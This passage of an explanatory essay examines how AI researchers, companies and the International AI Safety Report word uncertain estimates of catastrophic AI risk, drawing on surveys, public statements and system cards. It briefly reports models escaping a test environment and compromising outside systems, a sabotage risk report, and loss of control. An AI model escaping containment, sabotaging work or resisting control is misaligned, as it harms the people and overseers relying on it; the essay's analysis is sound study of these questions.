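The experiments suggest that hedging protects an expert when listeners will see the outcome and remember what she said. It helps if they also have no more confident rival to turn to before then. A national weather service is in that position, but a financial adviser looking for clients is not. An expert who gives a moderate number or a range loses little trust beforehand and is judged less harshly if she turns out to be wrong, while one who says "not sure" loses respect immediately. Most participants were students and online volunteers judging strangers they would never deal with again, so the results are a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size over a long career.

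Some people hedge by saying nothing. In *Fool Me Once*, an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), the leader of a joint venture knew more than the other participants about how profitable an investment would be, and could recommend it. Leaders sometimes held back recommendations that might have been profitable, to protect their credibility.

Groups have their own reason to be vague. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people rated sources who gave ambiguous information about a medicine about half a standard deviation more credible than sources who contradicted one another. The gap was almost as large when the sources were doctors. So a panel that agrees on one vague statement will probably look more credible than one that publishes its members' different estimates, though its readers won't learn how much the members disagree.

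How much a hedge harms a listener depends on the decision she has to make. Suppose a farmer can harvest early and lose £20,000, or wait and lose £50,000 if there is a storm. She should harvest early if the chance of a storm is above 40%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60% but says 45% does her no harm, because she harvests early anyway. If the forecaster says 30%, the farmer waits, and her expected loss rises from £20,000 to £30,000. Her neighbour, who has little to lose by harvesting early, would do so at either 30% or 60%, so the hedge doesn't harm him. Forecasters usually don't know their listeners' thresholds, so they can't tell whom they are harming.

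Listeners who hear vague words have to guess the number. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study of a volcanic eruption in which more people recommended evacuation after reading a numerical range, such as 73 to 83%, than after reading the equivalent words.

Telling people that evidence is uncertain also makes them less willing to act on it. In the Norwegian and American trials, people who read about the uncertainty in the evidence were less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect against COVID-19. That is sensible if the evidence is weak. But if the researchers had overstated their uncertainty, some readers would have given up a useful precaution, and they could not have detected the overstatement from the text.

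## Do AI researchers say in public what they believe about the risk?

Readers rarely know whether an expert has softened a number unless the expert tells them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, came close to admitting this in a recorded question-and-answer session that year. About 38 minutes in, he said that he actually thought the existential risk from AI was above 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said that 10 to 20% was a plausible figure after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

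### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton has usually given the public the lower figure. He told CBS that the risk of AI taking control from humans was 10 to 20%, according to Fox 5 New York's *'Godfather of AI' issues 'dire' warning about future of humanity*. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. AI could take control without killing everyone, so the two answers may be consistent. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at about 50%, so someone who looks up his opinion could find either figure.

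When an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 about AI wiping out humanity, he gave no number. He said it was "not inconceivable. That's all I'll say", which is consistent with any probability above zero. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* gives the context of the remark.

Hinton's 10 to 20% could be honest deference. An expert who disagrees with colleagues she respects has reason to doubt her own analysis, and may sensibly move toward theirs. Suppose Hinton's own analysis puts the risk at 50%, and he takes his colleagues' view to be 5%, the median in a well-known survey of AI researchers. If he gives his own view 22% of the weight, he arrives at about 15%. That is a lot of deference for someone who helped to found the field, but 15% would then be what he believes after allowing for his own possible mistakes, and stating it would not be hedging.

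Hinton's wording fits better with shading his estimate toward the consensus than with being persuaded by his colleagues. He said that he "actually" thinks the risk is higher but doesn't say so, whereas someone who had been persuaded would have no higher belief to withhold. By the formula for the football pundit, a person who believes 50% and says 15% is acting as if a false alarm would be almost six times as bad for him as a missed danger. But Hinton did not mention embarrassment or his reputation, and he disclosed both numbers on video, which would be odd if he were protecting his reputation. One spontaneous answer can't settle which account is right.

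Researchers who honestly defer to their colleagues can still mislead the public. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 50% and four others each put it at 10%, for an average of 18%. If the first publishes 18% out of respect for the others, who publish 10%, a journalist who averages the five published numbers will get less than 12%, because that average counts the four lower estimates twice.

### September 2026

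Two years after Hinton's admission, Jacob Coxon accused many senior people in AI of something similar. Coxon, who was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear.

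Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects some of the posts that followed over the next two days. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called the fear a common sentiment among peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

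Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calling a loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act".

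At the end of the month, Reuters published extracts from video testimonials that Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, had collected from current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post ran the report as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In one video, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both companies, told Reuters that he and the rest of the field had a responsibility "to be direct".

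Some estimates were much higher. In *Will AI kill us all*, Klainerman (2026) notes that Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Hubinger must already have held this view, because he replied too quickly for Coxon to have changed his mind. His peers were already worried too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews in 2025 with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe risks. The interviewers chose people who worked at leading companies or had published on the subject, so they were not typical researchers, but they were the kind of people Coxon was describing.

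People who agreed with Coxon in September may have spoken publicly before. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes two estimates of the risk from 2023, 70% by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and over 80% by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. That year hundreds of researchers and several company heads also signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed another, which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Joint statements like these don't show how worried each signatory is, since someone who wanted an immediate slowdown and someone who only wanted the option could both sign the July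 text.

Replies to a famous post are a poor sample of opinion, because researchers who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to write, and some may have preferred not to quarrel with colleagues in public. Zeteo's nine experts are a poor sample too, because it picked them for sounding the alarm. In their replies, Hubinger, Wang and Turner supported Coxon's claim about the fear, but not his more specific charge that senior people talk more mildly to journalists than to one another.

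Even the alarmed statements were imprecise. Someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both say "above 10%." "Entirely possible" strengthens "possible," a word Sherman Kent wanted intelligence analysts to use without modifiers. Christiano's "meaningful risk" has no number. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him at about 50% for doom in general, but he was describing a nearer and therefore less likely event, and he may not have had a number for it. Wolfe's post shows that a person can decline to give a probability and still be alarmed.

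### What researchers tell surveys

Experts can answer a survey without having their names published beside their numbers, so surveys offer a rough check on whether the field is holding back in public. The best-known one covered 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question was about the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

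Other groups have since answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its expert panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on 272 experts. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, covers people who work in national security. The smallest group was 59 attendees at a February 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders.

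| Who answered | The event | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
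| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same event | Median 10% |
| MIT panel | Catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks by 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 of the 24 |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI kills at least 10 million people by 2050 | 40% of them gave 5% or more |

The MIT figures look the most alarming because they use the lowest threshold for catastrophe. The experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would pass the financial threshold, though not all of that crime depends on AI. The Institute's median expert gave a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity only a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid.

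The Institute's figures for slow and rapid progress can't be averaged into one estimate unless we know how likely rapid progress is. An earlier report from the panel gave a figure of 23%, which was the experts' prediction of the share of their fellow panellists who would eventually say that the rapid scenario came closest to events, though the report seemed to present it as the probability of rapid progress. The Institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

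The format a question asks for can affect the answer more than the respondent's opinion does. In research the same institute published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, while people who gave it as "1 in X" had a median of about 1 in 15 million.

With those limits in mind, the surveys don't suggest that most AI researchers privately hold the views that Hubinger and Nanda expressed in public. The median estimate of 5% has no deadline, while Hubinger put the risk above 10% within ten years. But that survey is three years old, and opinion may have moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result doesn't show how likely they think extinction is,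 because someone who puts it at 2% could reasonably want a slowdown.

Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey responded, and worried people may also have been more likely to answer, which would make the 5% too high. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends the method in its *FAQ* and points out that a larger survey had a response rate of 4%. That survey's results made AI researchers look more "normal" than their public image. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way encourages alarm, and linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as an existential threat.

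Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the 2023 question, and their average answer was 50.5%. The researchers attributed the gap from the 2023 result partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress.

### Why honest estimates can differ so much

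In 2023 Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, put his p(doom) somewhere between 10 and 90%. That range may be exactly what he thought, even though it sounds like a refusal to answer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for making such estimates. Each depends on personal judgements about when very capable AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how well governments will respond.

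Small uncertainties about each step compound into a large uncertainty about the result. Suppose catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and an expert can only put the probability of each between 46% and 97%. Multiplying the low figures gives about 10% and multiplying the high ones gives about 91%, so the expert's range for catastrophe covers most of the scale even though they have an opinion about every step.

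Leike's range of 10 to 90% is also more alarming than it sounds. If he has no reason to favour either end, the single number that minimises his expected Brier score is 50%. The range may therefore describe how unsure he is of his estimate, while the estimate itself is close to even. A range this wide would also suit someone who wanted to avoid being wrong, since almost no outcome would contradict it. An interviewer could learn more by asking which single number he would use to make a decision, and what evidence would move him to 10% or to 90%.

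Experts differ from one another at least as much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of doom at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks it is effectively zero. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates from experts and superforecasters for AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who said exactly zero. If everyone were shifting their estimates toward one consensus, we would expect the estimates to cluster, as the 2024 polls did.

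Field's survey suggests that AI experts fall into two groups, each with its own consensus. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and their other beliefs clustered around these two views. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

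Vague questions hid much of this disagreement. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A newspaper could have used the same survey to report either that experts are worried or that they think the worry has gone too far.

Many researchers who are not worried about AI risk may not have studied it. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them. Either way, the unworried could be saying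 what they believe.

### Reasons to sound more worried

Researchers can also gain from sounding alarmed. Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman. Companies may benefit too, because a machine that could end the world would have to be powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, who works there, wrote that the fear was not marketing and that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share sale raised billions.

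Thomas's offer is weak evidence of sincerity because nobody can take him up on it. Coxon's resignation is better evidence because he gave up a job. Hubinger's post is hard to explain as marketing because he told the public that his employer had no plan for the problem he works on. Hall said in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved the post.

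Safety researchers would be more worried than other experts even if nobody exaggerated, because people who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organisers had chosen the 59 attendees partly for their shared beliefs, and had given them memos about AI takeover to read before polling them. This could explain much of the difference between the attendees' median of 25% and the AI researchers' 5%.

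Some critics go further and say that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk seeming high. Others reply that these researchers could earn more in other work, and that by the same argument AI developers play down the danger, since their profits depend on people feeling safe. Because the argument applies equally well to both groups, we can't use it to determine who is exaggerating.

The mathematician Klainerman accuses people who worry about AI risk of being overconfident, but not of being dishonest. He argues that AI systems improve themselves only within goals and tests that people have set, and that nobody has shown how the improvement could continue without human direction. He therefore considers it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

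Security specialists have more practical doubts. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, which helped persuade Coxon to speak out. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. But he would not predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that a motivated group of 10,000 cooperating agents would eventually find a way through. Neither gave a low probability of extinction, so their doubts are more about what the recent incidents prove than about how great the danger is.

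### What speaking can cost

Employees may also hold back for subtler reasons than fear of looking foolish. In the Palisade testimonials, researchers said that AI companies celebrated the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has urged worried colleagues to show more courage, but that is easier for someone whose employer already shares the worry.

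Some employees may see little reason to risk an argument by speaking up if they don't expect it to change anything. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found it increasingly hard to shape the direction of the technology before she left in 2024.

Leaving a company removes some of these pressures. Coxon published his warning as he resigned, Turner had already left DeepMind, and Irving now works at a nonprofit. These cases fit the idea that staff hold back while employed, but worry may also make people leave. Hubinger, Wang and Thomas posted under their own names while working at Anthropic, so it was at least possible to speak out there.

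### How strong is the evidence?

Nobody can check extinction estimates against outcomes, but the same experts have made forecasts that we can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a panel like this proved consistently too timid about ordinary questions, we would have some reason to suspect its catastrophe figures too, but only a weak one, because skill at forecasting crime statistics may not carry over to events that have never happened.

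Comparing private and public statements gives the best evidence of hedging, but only for a few people. Hinton is the only one here who has stated both of his numbers, and he may have been sincerely deferring to others. Coxon's charge is second-hand, like Hansen's account of what glaciologists told him, but Coxon's has more support because colleagues publicly confirmed the underlying fear. Some senior researchers have therefore probably sounded calmer than they were, but how many, and by how much, is unknown.

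None of these surveys compared named and anonymous answers from the same AI researchers, or from two randomly chosen halves of one group. The closest available comparison is between the panels and surveys and the public statements, but these differ in who answered, what they answered and when. A proper test would ask staff at several AI companies the same question, with a fixed date and format, and tell a random half that their answers would appear under their names. An outside organisation would have to run it, since employees may doubt their own company's promise of anonymity.

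## How do AI companies and official reports word what they do not know?

AI companies publish official judgements of how dangerous each new model is, and they often word these judgements to fit a wide range of private beliefs.

### "Could not rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's safety policy requires these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education make or use weapons such as dangerous viruses. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

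The policy requires Anthropic to apply the higher standard unless it has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold, so proof of danger isn't needed. Anthropic therefore switched on software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, along with more than 100 security controls meant mainly to stop thieves from copying the model. It also kept the option of removing these protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

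OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines "High" capability, but treated the agent as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes an employee who couldn't say for sure that the agent had this ability, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong protections. Google DeepMind also added safeguards to a model that year after an early warning about chemical and biological risk, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

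The companies may have been unable to say anything firmer. Researchers who tested the danger directly could break national security laws or weapons treaties, so they use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A model that fails these tests is probably not much help to a weapon-maker, but passing may show only that the model knows a lot. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab procedures, yet a novice using it would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. Early trials that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no benefit from AI. A later trial found substantial benefit on stand-in tasks.

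### The same words for 2% and 90%

"Cannot rule out" is a good reason to act when precautions cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost £1 million and would prevent £100 million of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger is above 1%, so a company should switch them on whether it puts that chance at 2% or 90%. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*, OpenAI defended early action in these terms, saying it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological threat occurred before deciding on safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for classing its agent as High without definitive evidence.

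But a government might also be deciding whether to spend £30 million on a programme that would prevent the same £100 million of harm. It should go ahead only if the chance of danger is above 30%, and it can't tell from "cannot rule out" whether the chance is that high. The phrase makes the danger sound larger than the company thinks it is if the company's estimate is 2%, and smaller if its estimate is 90%, and in either case the company can later point out that it never claimed to know.

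The phrase can be more informative with a range. Bengio and colleagues use it this way when they discuss how quickly AI developers are learning to do more with the same computing power. Studies suggest a threefold improvement each year, but can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, that range grows to between 16-fold and nearly 1,300-fold. The uncertainty is enormous, but readers can see its size and the best estimate.

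Companies don't always express doubt about a threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it announced that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4, its next level of protection. Obsolete, a publication that covers AI, objected that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised in its 2023 policy to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company may have had good grounds for its conclusion, but outsiders could not check it without a public definition.

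### How the wording changed in 2026

By September 2026 the companies were blunter about some dangers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "meets our Critical threshold" for hacking. This means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers can check this by letting a model attack real software in a closed environment. They can't run an equivalent test for biological weapons, which may be why companies are less direct about them.

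Anthropic worded one judgement about biological weapons in several ways in its *System Card* (2026), which covers two versions of its new model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A few pages later, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. After the test results, it concludes that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. A journalist could accurately quote any of these. The test scores were high, and on one set of virology questions the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22.

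Anthropic also had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts needed to design a new kind of weapon. In June, it had judged that the previous model, Mythos 5, could not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It attached "some uncertainty" to this conclusion in the summary, but wrote in the main text that it had "determined" that the model did not cross the threshold.

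The evidence for that conclusion was mixed. In one exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. In separate tests, biologists typically rated the model's help 2 out of 4, well below the level of a world-leading expert. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, points out that Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people found the model's ideas and judgement weak. Anthropic still restricted access to advanced biology features.

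Anthropic doesn't always assume the worst when evidence is unclear. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called this result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. These reasons are sensible, but similar doubts about weapons tests had led the company to treat the weapons threshold as crossed.

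In February, Anthropic (2026) assessed whether its latest model had crossed a threshold for AI that can do AI research. It said that "confidently ruling out" this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective, but decided that the model had not crossed it. Because it did not want to rely only on that judgement, it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work, similar to the document that crossing the threshold would have required.

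### Risk labels without numbers

Anthropic also describes in words the chance that one of its models will act against people's wishes and help to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put this risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In spring 2026, Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the label to "low", which it repeated in its September system card. None of these summaries gives a number, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, or how much higher "low" is.

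In the card, Anthropic attributed the August change to its "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Under the climate panel's system, greater uncertainty would lower the confidence rating but might not change the likelihood. Greater uncertainty can also justify raising the likelihood, however. Suppose a company was sure that the risk was 0.1%, and then an incident persuaded it that there was a one-in-ten chance the true figure was 5%. Its best single estimate would rise to about 0.6%, although it would still think 0.1% was the most likely figure.

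The earlier labels may have been overconfident. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that the company also raised its label for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its blocking software that it had failed to notice for eleven months. Both corrections were toward more danger, though two are too few to establish a pattern. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low, though this doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high.

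### What companies stand to gain

Companies have several reasons to prefer careful wording. Bengio and colleagues report that legal liability for harm caused by AI is unclear, and that companies which spend heavily on safety may lose ground to faster rivals. The computing needed to train a leading model costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, so developers need investors. Regulators also read the companies' risk assessments. Anthropic says it has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also removes some text from its public risk reports because it is commercially sensitive or could help people misuse its models.

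Readers can only infer how these pressures affect particular sentences. Fear of lawsuits or new rules would favour "we could not rule out" over "our model helps novices make weapons", but a company might also overstate a danger to avoid blame later or to make its product seem powerful.

The companies' behaviour is some evidence that their stated uncertainty in 2025 was sincere. Anthropic acted on its doubt by adopting ASL-3 safeguards, which use extra computing power and block some legitimate questions. A company that cared only about its image could have just announced that tests had found no definitive evidence of danger. But the safeguards don't show how likely Anthropic thought the danger was, since they would have been worth having at 2% or at 90%.

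### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned a regular scientific report on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It has some of the climate panel's purpose but not its procedure. Panel members nominated by about 30 countries comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the text, and governments do not approve the summary line by line. No government can therefore veto a sentence it dislikes. (The list of panel members' countries in the first edition included the United States. The list in the second does not.)

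The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI develops faster than evidence about its dangers arrives, so policymakers must either act before they know enough or wait until it may be too late. The wording of this idea changed a little between editions. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible". In the 2026 edition's corresponding passage, early action might lead to "ineffective or even harmful policies", and waiting could leave society "vulnerable to various risks". The newer wording makes early action sound riskier and waiting sound less dangerous. The writers may only have wanted clearer wording, but a minister who read only these passages could feel less urgency.

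The key points of the 2026 edition also describe disagreement about loss of control, meaning that AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it, differently from those of 2025. In 2025, some experts thought this implausible within several years, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 key points mention only experts who think it implausible and experts who think it likely enough to merit attention. The second group could include experts who think it probable, but readers can no longer tell that such experts exist. Neither summary gives the number of experts who hold each view.

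Elsewhere, the 2026 edition cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. These figures show how likely each group thinks this is and how far they disagree, which the passage on loss of control doesn't show.

The writers also present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. In one, AI barely improves after 2025, and in another it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. They call all four plausible, which rules out almost nothing and gives a planner no way to choose which to prepare for first. The scenario in which AI barely improves already looked unlikely by August, when rud.is noted that Anthropic's best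 tests of whether AI can automate research had saturated.

Unlike the climate panel, Bengio and colleagues don't tie the words in their main findings to fixed probabilities. They say AI will "likely" automate many kinds of office work, for example, but the reader has to guess whether that means 60% or 95%. They are more careful about the quality of the evidence. Each chapter on a risk lists what researchers don't know and why, and separates well-documented harms, such as fake images, from dangers studied mainly through theory and laboratory tests.

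The International AI Safety Report sometimes adds doubt to a company's wording. It says companies released models with extra safeguards after tests "could not rule out the possibility that they could meaningfully help novices" develop weapons. "Rule out", "possibility" and "could" each weaken the claim, so readers may think the companies had three separate doubts when they had only one.

### Waiting for evidence, or acting without it

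Politicians have drawn different conclusions from the same uncertainty. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley meeting, British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that he would not rush to regulate AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he set up an institute to test AI models. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, but wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

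The European Union took uncertainty as a reason to act. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice, published in July 2025, accept the precautionary principle for dangers that scientists do not yet have the data to assess fully. Two months later Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't set how safe a model must be. Such a law resolves part of the dilemma because it produces evidence and does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't help if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

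Some of the people who ask for more evidence would lose money from early rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, opposed SB 1047 and argues that governments should regulate only "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what people can already do with other tools. The firm's financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and many researchers without investments agree with it. But this standard requires proof of added danger, which is hard to get when nobody can legally run the decisive test.

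The tobacco industry is the standard example of using doubt to delay action. In 1954, American cigarette companies advertised in hundreds of newspapers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Four years later, three British industry scientists toured American companies and laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1969, an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product."

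Historians can call the tobacco industry's doubt dishonest because they have papers that show what the industry believed in private. Asking for evidence about AI looks similar, but without such papers nobody can tell whether a particular company or investor is insincere. The tobacco papers became public only after decades and many lawsuits. California's 2025 law also protects employees of AI companies who report catastrophic dangers, so evidence of what these companies privately believe could come out sooner.

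## Should warnings about AI be blunt or hedged?

Some people who fear AI may hide what they believe so that politicians will listen, much as the tobacco companies hid what they believed so that people would keep smoking. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligent AI, argues against this in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He says people who fear AI should say so plainly and often, even if they work in policy, because listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it.

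### Soares's argument

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs could perhaps help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries. The official feared that AI systems would improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

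The guests may have believed what they said about Iran. But if they feared extinction more, they were hedging by naming a milder danger instead.

Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, the failed California bill, draw opposite lessons from it. Soares had advised the drafters to name the threat of extinction and to propose rules strong enough to avert it. They wrote something milder, the legislature weakened it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker still. Soares looked at what national politicians were saying about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz warned of falling behind China, and J.D. Vance said that rules would protect big technology companies from new competitors. To Soares, this meant they saw the bill as red tape for an ordinary industry. He finds that unsurprising,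 because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. (The bill also required precautions against catastrophes, but by his account it barely alluded to extinction.)

Soares admits that he and his friend each found support for what they already thought. They also judged the bill by different standards. Soares recalls telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good to the public debate, though he says hindsight may have coloured his memory. His friend wanted the bill to become law, and a more alarming text would not have given Newsom the empirical evidence he wanted.

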